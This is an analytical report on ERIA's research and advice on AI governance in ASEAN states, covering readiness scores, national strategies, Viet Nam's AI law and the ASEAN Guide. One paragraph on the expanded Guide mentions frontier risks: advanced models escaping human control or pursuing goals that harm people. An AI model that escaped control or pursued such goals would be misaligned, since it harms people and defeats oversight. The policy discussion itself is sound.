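# ERIA's research and policy advice on AI governance in ASEAN states

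## What is ERIA, and what has it published on AI governance?

The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) is an international organisation in Jakarta that studies the economies of Southeast Asia and its neighbours and advises their governments. Since 2023 its staff have published papers and held meetings on AI governance, meaning the laws, guidelines and institutions through which states steer the use of artificial intelligence. ERIA cannot make rules, so its advice has an effect only to the extent that ministers and officials adopt it. In Southeast Asia, they act together through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

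### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN was founded on 8 August 1967. When ERIA's staff began writing about AI, ASEAN had ten member states: Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Lao PDR (Laos), Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Timor-Leste has since joined as the eleventh, too late to be counted in most of ERIA's work.

ASEAN's members decide by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote a reluctant government, and ASEAN has no parliament that can pass binding law. In practice, members can act together on AI in two ways. Ministers can endorse voluntary guidance, which states and firms can ignore without penalty. The digital ministers did this in February 2024 with the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Governments can also negotiate a binding agreement, which is slower. In September 2023, they began negotiating one on digital trade, the ASEAN Digital Economy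 Framework Agreement (DEFA).

A Secretariat in Jakarta supports ASEAN's work. The chair rotates among member states each year, and the country holding it draws up a list of economic projects for its term, which ASEAN calls priority economic deliverables. ERIA does much of its work for that list.

### An institute with sixteen governments behind it

In August 2006 Toshihiro Nikai, then Japan's minister of economy, trade and industry, proposed ERIA to ASEAN's economic ministers as an East Asian version of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body that does policy research for mostly rich countries. He promised more than 10 billion yen over ten years, according to the *History* page on ERIA's website. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe then took the proposal to the East Asia Summit, a meeting of leaders from what were then sixteen countries, who agreed to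 it in Singapore on 21 November 2007. Hidetoshi Nishimura's *The ERIA Story* dates the formal agreement to the Cebu summit in January of that year, but the chairman's statement from Singapore, excerpted in ERIA's *First Five Years*, supports the later date. ERIA opened on 3 June 2008. Its founding task was to do research and make recommendations for economic integration, and its AI papers keep to that task by focusing on jobs, trade and small firms.

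Despite its name, ERIA is not an organ of ASEAN. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists sixteen member countries: the ten ASEAN states, Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand and the Republic of Korea. Each country has a representative on the Governing Board, and ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, is also a member. In its account of the June 2025 board meeting, ERIA (2025) describes the board as its highest decision-making body, which oversees management and approves operations.

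In *Welcoming Remarks by the Secretary-General of ASEAN*, delivered to the board a year later, Kao (2026) asked the governors to help complete a memorandum of understanding between ASEAN and ERIA that was still in draft. Kao also welcomed the member states' recognition that ERIA needs adequate resources, and named AI governance, critical minerals and the energy transition among the subjects on which ASEAN will need "sharp, timely analysis".

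ERIA, which is based in Jakarta, advises ministers in several ways. The oldest is to report research to them directly. Researchers presented two trial projects to the economic and energy ministers in August 2007, before ERIA formally existed. Governments also commission work. In its summary of 2025 projects, ERIA (2025) records a request from Indonesia's Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs for studies on joining the OECD, and one from the ASEAN Secretariat for draft guidelines on biochar, a charcoal that farmers make from crop waste. The most direct way is to work on the ASEAN chair's list of priorities. For the Philippines' term in 2026, ERIA is preparing a strategy for stockpiling oil, and the ASEAN Summit plans to adopt the resulting roadmap.

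Neither of ERIA's main papers on AI governance, the 2023 discussion paper and the 2025 policy brief, names a government that requested it. Both address ASEAN in general, and no one is obliged to reply.

### Papers, panels and projects since 2023

ERIA's first substantial publication on AI governance, and its longest, is *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Discussions in ASEAN* (Isono and Prilliadi, 2023). It argues that the region should take up AI at once and sets out what it should do. Ikumo Isono was a senior economist at ERIA and Hilmy Prilliadi was a research associate. The text is a discussion paper, a format economists use to circulate work for comment. It reviews other researchers' studies and published rankings, and contains no original survey or dataset.

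The ASEAN Secretariat hosted a public event in Jakarta in June 2024, four months after the digital ministers had endorsed the ASEAN Guide. ERIA and Microsoft were "knowledge partners", and more than 650 people attended in person or online, according to ERIA's *11th ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue discusses governance to unlock AI opportunity* (2024). Microsoft has an obvious stake in how the region regulates AI, and its regional director of legal and government affairs was among the speakers. ERIA's speaker, Daisuke Nakayama, chief manager of its Digital Innovation and Sustainable Economy Centre (E-DISC), focused on the gap between member states that are advancing quickly and those that lack the technology and research money.

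E-DISC is ERIA's digital arm, and much of its work concerns young companies. Its projects for 2025 included a training programme for start-ups, research on them and an award. It has also approached AI through start-ups. ERIA's *Unlocking ASEAN’s AI Start-up Potential* (2025) describes a roundtable that the centre held in April 2025 for officials, founders and academics.

ERIA wrote the most in 2025. A paper on data governance appeared in January and a newspaper opinion piece on a regional language model in April. From January to May, ERIA also worked on a Japan–ASEAN AI Innovation Co-creation Roadmap, a plan for joint projects and investment. Governance was one of its six strands, which also included talent and infrastructure. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* (Prilliadi, 2025), a four-page policy brief published in May, recommends writing AI provisions into DEFA. At a ministerial roundtable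 in Kuala Lumpur in August, Aladdin Rillo, ERIA's managing director for policy design and operations, called for closer cooperation on AI standards and cross-border data (ERIA, 2025).

In 2026, ERIA's most visible voice on AI governance has been Randeep Kaur, its Digital and AI Policy Economist, who has spoken mostly at events. In May, Kaur discussed the limits of existing data protection frameworks once AI is involved (The Jakarta Post, *ASEAN told to strengthen approaches frameworks for digital transformation*, 2026). In August, Kaur opened ERIA's panel at the ASEAN Law Forum in Ha Noi. The panel discussed AI in courts and public offices, and how much of the technology a state needs to control for itself. Viet Nam's justice ministry and the ASEAN Secretariat organised the forum, with ERIA, the European Union and two United Nations agencies as co-organisers (ERIA, 2026).

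In its project list for 2026, ERIA names the use of AI, together with "broader science and technology", as one of six priorities (ERIA, 2026). Of the six projects under this priority, only one has AI in its title, a regional programme on AI in health for the Philippines' chairmanship. Another measures how ready Brunei is for DEFA. A study of AI in agriculture appears elsewhere in the list. None of the titles mentions AI governance. The list suggests that ERIA wants to help countries use AI and deals with rules in the course of that work.

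An ERIA volume on the digital economy of the Indo-Pacific also includes a chapter on the legal challenges of AI by Rostam J. Neuwirth, an outside scholar.

### Whose view is "ERIA's view"?

These items differ in authority. A discussion paper has room to lay out its evidence, so readers can check it. The 2025 brief is only a few columns long, and most of the support for its argument is in the works it cites. An opinion piece is written to persuade, and an official's speech may reach ministers directly but contain very little that anyone could test.

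The papers also do not represent ERIA's official position. A disclaimer on the last page of Prilliadi's brief says the findings "do not necessarily reflect the views and policies of" ERIA, its Governing Board, its Academic Advisory Council or the governments they represent. This wording is standard for a research body, but it matters here because the board includes members from China, India, Japan and Australia as well as the ASEAN states, and they seem unlikely to agree on a detailed line about AI regulation. The 2023 discussion paper has no such notice, but its cover names Isono and Prilliadi, who write throughout as "we".

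Rillo's speech is the closest thing to an institutional position, because Rillo is one of ERIA's senior managers and ERIA titled its report on the speech "ERIA Calls for Stronger ASEAN Cooperation". But a speech is not a board resolution, so "ERIA's view" on AI usually means the view of Isono, Prilliadi, Kaur or Rillo.

### Five reasons to discuss AI

In a 2023 paper published a year after ChatGPT's release, Isono and Prilliadi gave five reasons why ASEAN could not put off AI governance. Their argument is the fullest in ERIA's work on the subject.

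The paper begins with unequal readiness for AI. Singapore ranks near the top of the world for its capacity to use AI, while Cambodia, Lao PDR and Myanmar rank far down, so the gains could go mostly to countries that are already ahead. The same may happen within each country, between large and small firms, town and countryside, or men and women. The paper acknowledges that it has little data on these internal gaps.

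Isono and Prilliadi begin their discussion of **jobs** with three effects of automation that labour economists commonly distinguish. Automation displaces people from some tasks, changes productivity in ways that can raise or lower wages, and creates new tasks that need people, which economists call the reinstatement effect. The net result depends on which effect is strongest and how quickly it takes hold.

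For language models, Isono and Prilliadi draw on a 2023 study by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries were the most exposed to AI in general. When the ranking was adjusted for language models, telemarketers came first, and the next eight were all teaching occupations in higher education. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Isono and Prilliadi point out that exposure does not necessarily mean job loss, because a highly exposed worker might instead earn more in the same job.

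From this they hypothesise that language models will replace some jobs, especially in the middle of the skill range but also higher up, while new demand will appear mainly at the top. They worry most that the change could happen faster than in earlier waves of automation, because ChatGPT is cheap and open to everyone, and a firm can adapt the underlying model to its own business. Workers who lose their jobs might not have the skills for the new ones. But they write that a rapid split of the workforce into low-skilled and high-skilled "remains speculative at this point", and that confirming it would require solid empirical analysis.

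Their caution is justified, because their diagram of how jobs will shift by skill level is conjecture and the little evidence they have from Southeast Asia does not show a single regional pattern. Studies by Sorgner (2019) and by Carbonero and colleagues (2023) found a larger share of occupations exposed to AI in urban Viet Nam than in Lao PDR, where many people are still subsistence farmers. In both countries, AI tended to threaten women's work more than men's, although women were less likely to hold the most exposed jobs. The policy implications are modest and fairly safe: retrain workers, reform education, and do the research with ASEAN data instead of relying on American figures. Of these, ERIA has visibly pursued training. In sessions that eTrade for all reported in 2026, Kaur and two colleagues sorted the skills workers will need into six layers, from basic digital literacy to advanced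 AI.

The paper's third reason is bias, which it links to a wish for AI that suits "ASEAN values". The main cases all come from Europe and the United States. DALL-E 2, an image generator, overwhelmingly drew white men when asked for a chief executive. Amazon dropped a recruitment program that marked down women's CVs, and the Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm that treated dual citizenship as a warning sign. Isono and Prilliadi offer no comparable case from Southeast Asia. Their regional argument is that models trained mainly on English text and rich-country records may serve the region's many languages badly. That argument is sound without the appeal to values, which they describe as inclusiveness and respect for cultural differences, values most other regions would also claim.

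Isono and Prilliadi also feared that **foreign regulation** written for advanced economies would suit Southeast Asia poorly and burden small firms most. In 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, and the G7 countries had begun talks on common principles. European rules have effects abroad because firms that serve European customers must follow them and other governments may copy them, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Isono and Prilliadi wanted ASEAN to study foreign rules and develop its own policies.

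The last reason is **timing**. Negotiators had just begun work on DEFA, officials were drafting the ASEAN Guide, and ASEAN's digital master plan was due to expire in 2025. With so many texts still open to change, ASEAN could add AI to all of them as part of a single digital policy, which would be harder later. Some of those texts were soon finished. The Guide came out three months after the paper, and by June 2026 Kao was describing ASEAN's Community Vision 2045 and its strategic plans as already adopted.

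## How does ERIA compare the AI strategies and rules of member states?

ERIA has compared the member states' AI policies twice, both times using other organisations' figures. In 2023 Isono and Prilliadi used a count of policy initiatives and two international rankings to show how unequally prepared the ten states were. In 2025 Prilliadi counted national strategies and plotted governance scores against a forecast of AI's economic impact. The gaps between countries are real and large, but ERIA says little about the content of any state's rules except Singapore's, and several states have changed their rules since.

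### A count of policy initiatives

The count comes from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online database of governments' AI policies. In May 2023 it had 25 entries for Singapore, six for Viet Nam, five for Thailand and one for Indonesia. The other six members had none. Isono and Prilliadi also give totals for some of ASEAN's dialogue partners, the non-member countries it holds regular talks with: 34 for Australia, 24 for Japan, 23 for India, 22 for China and 14 for the Republic of Korea.

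Singapore's total is higher than China's, which suggests that the count does not measure how much a government is doing about AI. A national strategy and a minor programme each add one to the total.

A count of zero is even less informative. The Philippines adopted an AI roadmap in 2021 and Malaysia published one in 2022, according to *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Trade Review of ASEAN* (2026), so both had a national AI policy when the database showed none for them. Isono and Prilliadi accurately write only that these countries' policies "were not listed", but they use the count as evidence of how policy preparedness varies. By that measure, Malaysia looks no better prepared than Myanmar.

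### What the readiness scores measure

Their other main source is the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes each year. The 2022 edition covered 181 countries, including all ten ASEAN members. Until 2024 the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights calculated the 2024 score by grouping 40 indicators into three pillars (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure) and taking the plain average of the three. A country could therefore raise its score by improving its data or infrastructure without changing its rules.

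The table lists the 2022 scores alongside those from two later editions. Databoks' *Singapore the most AI ready East Asian nation* reproduces the 2024 scores, the last before Oxford Insights changed its method. The 2025 scores come from Iida, Rahim and colleagues' (2026) report for Oxford Insights.

| Member state | 2022 score (world rank) | 2024 score | 2025 world rank | 2025 governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
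| Singapore | 84.1 (2) | 84.3 | 7 | 78.3 |
| Malaysia | 67.4 (29) | 71.4 | 38 | 78.5 |
| Thailand | 64.6 (31) | 66.2 | 34 | 70.4 |
| Indonesia | 60.9 (43) | 65.9 | 46 | 61.3 |
| Philippines | 55.4 (54) | 58.5 | 43 | 83.3 |
| Viet Nam | 54.0 (55) | 61.4 | 45 | 88.1 |
| Brunei | 48.1 (67) | 55.5 | 97 | 35.1 |
| Myanmar | 32.5 (126) | 34.3 | 173 | 13.7 |
| Lao PDR | 31.7 (129) | 36.1 | 125 | 45.2 |
| Cambodia | 31.2 (132) | 36.6 | 118 | 53.4 |

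Every state scored higher in 2024 than in 2022. Viet Nam and Brunei gained more than seven points, while Singapore's score barely rose. But the difference between Singapore and the lowest-scoring member fell only from 53 points to 50, so the gap that worried Isono and Prilliadi remained.

The 2025 ranks are not comparable with the older ones. Oxford Insights now measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", including in schools, hospitals and the wider economy. It uses 69 indicators in six pillars and ranks 195 countries. Singapore's drop from 2nd to 7th is therefore not evidence that its government has become less capable.

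Oxford Insights also had to correct the 2025 edition a month after publishing it because some scores were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the original December ranks, which put the Philippines 49th and Viet Nam 57th. The correction moved them up to 43rd and 45th, and raised the Philippines' governance score from 70.84 to 83.34 without any change in policy. A difference of ten places in this index is therefore weak support for an argument.

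The size of the gap also depends on the index used. Isono and Prilliadi also cite the Global AI Index from the British media company Tortoise, which scores 61 countries relative to the United States, set at 100. Singapore came 6th with 38.7, Malaysia 43rd with 16.7, Viet Nam 52nd with 11.6 and Indonesia 53rd with 11.5. The other six ASEAN members do not appear. Malaysia's score is 80% of Singapore's in the 2022 readiness index but 43% in Tortoise's. Isono and Prilliadi report both sets of figures without discussing the difference.

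The governance column is more useful than the totals for comparing rules, and it puts the states in a different order. Viet Nam has the highest governance score in ASEAN, ten points above Singapore, although Singapore ranks 38 places higher overall. The column does not separate states with an AI law from states with voluntary guidelines, because Iida and colleagues deliberately accept either as a route to readiness. They described Viet Nam as still drafting its AI legislation, so its score cannot reflect a law in force.

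### Singapore in detail, the others by name

Isono and Prilliadi describe only Singapore's approach at any length. Its Personal Data Protection Commission proposed the Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework on 23 January 2019 to guide companies in developing and using AI ethically. The government later added AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit meant to make AI systems more transparent, and set up the AI Verify Foundation so that open-source developers around the world could help build such tools. Isono and Prilliadi call this approach "adaptive" because the government moved away from prohibition and control.

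The paper calls Singapore's approach AI "regulation" and mentions laws as part of it, but names no AI law. The framework it describes is guidance, and AI Verify is a set of tools. The OECD likewise describes Singapore as relying on voluntary frameworks and guidelines.

Isono and Prilliadi also admire how Singapore promotes AI. It trains engineers through an apprenticeship programme, and the applications they list include planning freight routes and inspecting building façades with drones. They also list predictive policing as an example of better public services. It is odd that they do so without comment, since their paper also covers the Dutch benefits scandal.

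The other nine states receive much less coverage. For Viet Nam, Thailand and Indonesia, the policy discussion gives little more than the title of each national strategy. Malaysia is praised for its digital infrastructure, and Isono and Prilliadi cite a 2020 finding that both Malaysia and Singapore relied on private companies for knowledge and risk assessment when they began making AI policy. Cambodia, Lao PDR and Myanmar appear mainly as countries that need help with their legal frameworks. Brunei and the Philippines appear only in the readiness table.

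This imbalance weakens the paper's advice. Isono and Prilliadi want other members to learn from Singapore, but Singapore is a rich city-state with an unusually capable civil service. Thailand or Viet Nam might be a more practical model for Cambodia, but the paper doesn't give Cambodian officials a way to judge that.

### Six strategies and a scatter plot

Prilliadi's May 2025 brief opens by stating that "only six" member states have explicit AI strategies, while the rest rely on broader digital policies. He does not name the six. The OECD reached the same number in December 2025 and named Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. The two counts may not be independent, because the OECD's wording is very close to Prilliadi's, but the OECD also lists the documents it counted, so readers can check them.

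The total depends on what counts as a strategy. The ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026), which uses data from before October 2025, lists a National Data and AI Strategy for Brunei and a National AI Strategy for Lao PDR, which would bring the total to eight. The OECD treated both as unfinished two months later, which suggests that the Secretariat included drafts.

Prilliadi then uses a scatter plot to argue that strategies matter. He writes that states with a strategy score higher on governance and stand to gain more from AI. The horizontal axis shows each state's governance and ethics score in the 2024 readiness index. The vertical axis shows the share of GDP that AI will contribute in 2030, according to a 2020 forecast by the consultancy Kearney and the Singaporean investment firm EDBI.

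The part about governance is accurate as a description. In the 2025 edition of the index, all six states with a strategy score higher on governance than any of the four without one. Indonesia is the lowest of the six at 61.3, and Cambodia is the highest of the other four at 53.4.

The plot cannot show that strategies bring economic gains, though, because its vertical axis shows forecast gains, not observed ones. A bigger problem is that the forecasts for four of the six states came before the strategies that are meant to explain them. Kearney and EDBI published the forecasts in 2020, but Viet Nam and the Philippines adopted their first strategies in 2021, and Thailand and Malaysia adopted theirs in 2022.

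The pattern also has simpler possible explanations. Richer states can afford more regulators and better networks, and consultants may expect their firms to profit more from AI. Isono and Prilliadi themselves wrote in 2023 that economic development contributes significantly to readiness. *Judicious Use of AI Can Help Vietnam Become a High-income Country* (Dang 2026) notes that Viet Nam scores above what its income predicts, which assumes that readiness generally rises with income. But Brunei is rich and scores below Cambodia on governance, so income cannot fully explain the pattern. With ten countries at most, a scatter plot cannot separate these influences. A better test would follow the same countries over time and check whether firms adopted AI faster after a strategy than before it.

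Prilliadi cautions that "governance and ethics are not the only factors", but in the same sentence again makes a causal claim, writing that the figures "highlight how national AI policies enhance governance capacity". The causation could just as well run the other way, with capable governments being the ones that write strategies.

### Where "10%–18% of GDP" comes from

The plot draws on a forecast by Kearney and EDBI, which is also the source of the brief's GDP estimate. According to the brief's summary, AI "is expected to contribute 10%–18%" of ASEAN's GDP, which the main text puts at nearly US$1 trillion by 2030. The OECD repeats the estimate and credits Kearney directly.

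A reader of the brief could easily take the forecast for ERIA's own. The summary gives no source for it, and the main text gives sources only at the end of a longer passage, where Prilliadi cites Kearney and EDBI together with two ERIA publications. One of these, the 2023 discussion paper, does not contain the forecast.

The estimate is also old. Kearney and EDBI made it two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they could not have accounted for the technology that Isono and Prilliadi thought would change work fastest. The number may well be too low. ERIA neither updated it nor explained how Kearney and EDBI had arrived at it, so it is weak support for a policy recommendation in 2025.

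### A closer look at Indonesia

In May 2026, ERIA focused on a single country's rules at a closed-door roundtable in Jakarta. It held the event with the Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit that partners with Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and the ride-hailing company Grab. Academics, IBM, a business council and officials from two Indonesian ministries took part. ERIA's Rillo told them that "the question is no longer whether to regulate", and that institutions should now fit the markets they oversee.

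The most detailed account is Tech for Good Institute's *Translating AI Principles into Practice in Indonesia* (2026). A draft Presidential Regulation on AI was under review at presidential level. Participants expected it to give ministries and local governments a common framework, because most of the many new rules Indonesia had issued in recent years were still divided by traditional sector. They thought clearer and better-coordinated rules would help more than more laws would. Companies mainly wanted to avoid conflicting standards at home and abroad.

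Participants also doubted that the state could apply the laws it had already passed. The Personal Data Protection Law is in force, but officials have yet to write some of the secondary regulations it needs. Data often cannot move even within one ministry, because directorates define it differently and disagree over who owns it. Agencies tend to share data with each other through one-off arrangements. Neither of ERIA's papers has this kind of detail on any member state, and a readiness score cannot convey it. However, this account is an organiser's summary of a private meeting, so readers cannot tell who held which view or how many agreed.

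The roundtable's joint press release, Tech for Good Institute's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026), includes a projection by Indonesia's planning ministry that the country's digital economy will reach Rp22,513 trillion by 2045. The release converts this to US$1.4 billion, but at roughly 16,000 rupiah to the dollar, it should be US$1.4 trillion. The Jakarta Post printed the wrong dollar figure and attributed the projection to "an ERIA report referencing" the ministry.

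### The rules the states have now

The next table shows what each state had adopted by December 2025, according to the OECD and the ASEAN Secretariat, with later changes for Viet Nam and Indonesia.

| Member state | National AI strategy | AI rules and guidance | In preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | None final | Voluntary guide (2024) | Strategy |
| Cambodia | None final | None specific to AI | Strategy for 2025–2030 |
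| Indonesia | 2020, with a roadmap in 2025 | Ethics circular (2023) | Presidential regulation |
| Lao PDR | None final | None specific to AI | Strategy |
| Malaysia | 2022 | Voluntary guidelines (2024) | Action plan to 2030 |
| Myanmar | None | None specific to AI | Strategy |
| Philippines | 2021, new versions in 2024 and 2025 | Privacy regulator's advisory on AI (2024) | Several bills |
| Singapore | 2019, new version in 2023 | Voluntary frameworks (2019, 2024) | – |
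| Thailand | 2022 | Voluntary guidelines (2022, 2024) | AI law |
| Viet Nam | 2021 | AI law (in force since March 2026) | – |

**Viet Nam**'s AI rules have changed the most since ERIA described them. In 2023, Isono and Prilliadi reported only a strategy and six database entries for the country. In December 2025, Viet Nam passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced most of the AI provisions in a digital technology law that had taken effect only in January 2026. The new law sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does, but puts more weight on national sovereignty and control over data.

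Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in Viet Nam. If the law requires an official check that a system meets its standards, the supplier must also set up a commercial presence or appoint a representative. A company that follows only Singapore's voluntary framework could still break the law in Viet Nam. The law also provides for a national AI fund and a sandbox, where firms can test new products under supervision.

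**Thailand** may follow. In December 2025, its government was considering draft principles for an AI law that would also be based on risk, with sandboxes and an AI Governance Center. In the **Philippines**, members of Congress have proposed a national AI authority. The country's privacy regulator explained in December 2024 how the existing Data Privacy Act applies to AI systems that process personal data, a type of rule that a count of AI strategies or AI laws would leave out.

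**Malaysia** set up a National AI Office in 2024 to coordinate policy. Its roadmap ran only to 2025, and its successor was still under discussion in December of that year. The OECD still puts Malaysia in its top category, "established framework", with Singapore and Viet Nam. That category covers both binding laws and voluntary guidelines, so it groups three states that place very different demands on companies.

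ERIA's account of **Singapore** is the least outdated, because the country still relies on voluntary frameworks, but it is incomplete. Since Isono and Prilliadi wrote, Singapore has published a second national strategy and a separate framework for generative AI, and has set up an AI Safety Institute that tests systems and does research.

Prilliadi's count of six strategies was still correct in December 2025 under the OECD's stricter definition. It may soon be out of date, because Cambodia opened consultations on a draft strategy in June 2025, and Brunei and Lao PDR were writing theirs. His remark that states without a strategy rely on broader digital policies was already too general, because Brunei has a guide specifically on AI.

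ERIA's comparisons don't include Timor-Leste, and neither does the ASEAN Secretariat's table of national policies in the *Outlook*. Iida and colleagues place it 179th of 195 countries, six places below Myanmar.

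## Does ERIA favour voluntary or binding rules?

ERIA's papers favour voluntary guidance first and national laws later, but they do not specify when that change should happen or which uses of AI need a law. They also say little about the guidance ASEAN has adopted.

### What the ASEAN Guide contains

The Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN, February 2024) is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, recommend or filter. It covers commercial and non-military or dual-use applications. Its main framework excludes chatbots and image generators, although ChatGPT had been available for more than a year when it was published. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, described the Guide as more a practical manual for organisations than a policy playbook for governments.

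It has seven principles:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when a company is using AI, and roughly why the system reached its decision.
- **Fairness and equity:** systems should not worsen existing discrimination.
- **Security and safety:** companies should assess risks and protect systems from attack.
- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and not manipulate them.
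- **Privacy and data governance:** companies should follow data protection law and control who can use the data.
- **Accountability and integrity:** the organisation that deploys a system answers for its decisions.
- **Robustness and reliability:** systems should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

A four-part governance framework sets out how a company should apply these principles. The company should decide who is responsible for AI, for instance by setting up an ethics board, though ASEAN concedes that a board may be too much for a small firm. It should also decide how closely people must supervise each system. It should manage the system from defining the problem to monitoring after launch, checking the data for bias along the way. Finally, it should tell customers when it uses AI and help its staff adapt.

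The advice on supervision is the most specific. A company rates how likely each system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and the rating helps it decide what role a person should have. With a human "in the loop", the system only makes recommendations and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to help with a diagnosis. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in, as in some self-driving cars. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone, as when an online shop recommends products.

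The ratings are loosely defined. Likelihood and severity can each be low or high. A system is minimal-risk if both are low and high-risk if either is high, which leaves no combination for the Guide's medium category. Companies also largely decide what counts as harm, because it depends on the context. Tomofuji (2026), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, points out that the Guide, unlike the EU AI Act, neither bans any systems nor defines which ones are high-risk. Two companies could therefore rate the same recruitment program differently while both following the Guide.

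An annex to the Guide provides a risk assessment template, adapted from one by Singapore's privacy regulator. Companies write down, for example, whether the expected benefits outweigh the costs, how likely and severe the harm might be, and how staff would take control of a safety-critical system. Most of the suggestions beside the questions begin with the word "consider". The completed form is a useful record, but the Guide does not require companies to show it to a regulator.

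ASEAN also makes five recommendations to national governments: train workers, support start-ups, invest in research, promote tools that help companies apply the Guide, and teach the public about AI. The five do not include passing an AI law. For the region, ASEAN proposes a working group on AI governance, an adaptation of the Guide for generative AI, and a compendium of examples from organisations. All of this is voluntary, and the Guide does not override any existing or future national law.

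Three months before the Guide came out, Isono and Prilliadi had asked for ASEAN guidelines that would consider "the region's cultures, societies, and economies". The Guide does so only in part. It recommends that companies take account of local norms and train systems on enough data in the relevant languages. But its template came from Singapore, as did three of its six case studies. The other three feature Aboitiz of the Philippines, Gojek of Indonesia and the global consultancy EY. None of the six comes from Cambodia, Lao PDR or Myanmar, the countries Isono and Prilliadi most wanted to help.

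### The 2025 expansion

ASEAN launched the generative AI version of its Guide at the digital ministers' meeting in January 2025. This expanded Guide (ASEAN, 2025) is for officials who make regional policy and explicitly leaves out recommendations for national governments. It covers nine policy areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways to show where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

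The proposals in each area appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and most involve sharing information or agreeing on terms. One of the more concrete proposals borrows an idea from cloud computing, where providers and customers divide responsibilities. A similar framework could set out what a model's developer, the company deploying it and the user each have to do. ASEAN could also agree on what counts as an AI incident and develop tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures. The expanded Guide is also voluntary.

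Its biggest addition is a page on "frontier and systemic risks", which the first Guide did not cover as a category. Frontier risks come from highly advanced models, which might provide information that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These models might also escape human control, or pursue goals that harm people, which researchers call misalignment. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include job losses, threats to privacy, and rising energy and water consumption.

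ASEAN put these risks under "future consideration". It reported broad consensus that the technology at the time could not escape human control, but said experts disagreed over whether and when that might change. That assessment is now almost two years old. Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) reported that the most advanced models were not yet widespread in the region. But someone could use a model hosted abroad to attack a target in Southeast Asia, so low local use offers limited protection.

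### What ERIA has said about the Guide

ERIA's first public involvement after the Guide's endorsement was the June 2024 dialogue it supported with Microsoft. ERIA reported that Nararya Soeprapto, a deputy secretary-general of ASEAN, promised to keep developing a "business-friendly" framework that would let companies invest in AI with confidence. A month later, ASEAN (2024) called the Guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for businesses. Officials from Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia took part in the dialogue, as did think tanks, start-ups, Microsoft and EY. ERIA's report lists no consumer group or trade union among the speakers.

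The published summary of Nakayama's remarks for ERIA contains no opinion on the Guide.

In the May 2025 brief, Prilliadi counts the Guide and its expansion as progress but writes that fragmented policies still hinder inclusive growth. He does not say whether the Guide has failed to reduce fragmentation because it is voluntary, vague or new, though each problem would need a different remedy.

Prilliadi also relies on the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, a plan for 2025–2030, to give member states a "structured and sustainable approach". Three months after Prilliadi's brief, however, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) reported in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* that ASEAN had released the roadmap but not endorsed or implemented it.

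ERIA has written very little about what the Guide contains. The 2023 paper came too early to assess it, and the 2025 brief covers it in a few sentences. Neither discusses the risk ratings, the template or the choice to let companies grade themselves. This gap is surprising because ERIA's main recommendation in 2023 included a guide of this kind.

### The case against copying the EU AI Act

Isono and Prilliadi wrote far more about the EU's AI Act, which was still in draft. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight and representative training data. They call the Act an important step towards safe and trustworthy AI, but they worry about what would happen if countries with fewer resources adopted it.

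Small firms might struggle most with binding rules. Isono and Prilliadi cite a 2022 survey by Liebl and Klein, who found that European start-ups feared higher costs, slower innovation and less venture capital. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products, but a start-up can't. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is about European firms, and much of it is about what they expected to happen. Isono and Prilliadi don't estimate the costs for a firm in Southeast Asia. They also report that established small firms and larger companies in Europe described similar difficulties, which complicates the argument.

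Isono and Prilliadi also worry about the Brussels effect, which spreads rules that may not suit other societies and could give European companies an advantage abroad.

ASEAN governments can prevent only the *de jure* form of the Brussels Effect, in which they copy EU law themselves. The *de facto* form works through the market, so a Thai company that sells a high-risk AI system in Europe has to follow the EU's AI Act whatever Thailand decides. Grab, the paper's own example of a well-governed Southeast Asian company, illustrates this effect. Its data council wrote an ethics framework for AI and also helped the company comply with the EU's data protection regulation.

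Two further objections concern who would implement the law. The Act leaves many details to technical standards bodies, which rely heavily on staff from big technology companies, so civil society may have little say. National regulators may also know less about AI than the companies they supervise.

The point about regulators is the strongest argument for caution in ASEAN, because several member states have fewer specialists than most EU countries. The point about standards doesn't favour voluntary rules, because companies would have even more influence over commitments they write themselves. In its expanded Guide, ASEAN also tells policymakers to align with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so voluntary rules would rely on the same kind of standards body.

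### Company commitments and "appropriate regulations"

Isono and Prilliadi's last recommendation is to encourage companies to act on their own. AI is moving so fast, they write, that "some argue that it is too late to wait" for regulations to take effect. They don't say who argues this, but they accept the conclusion and want policymakers to work with companies on voluntary guidelines.

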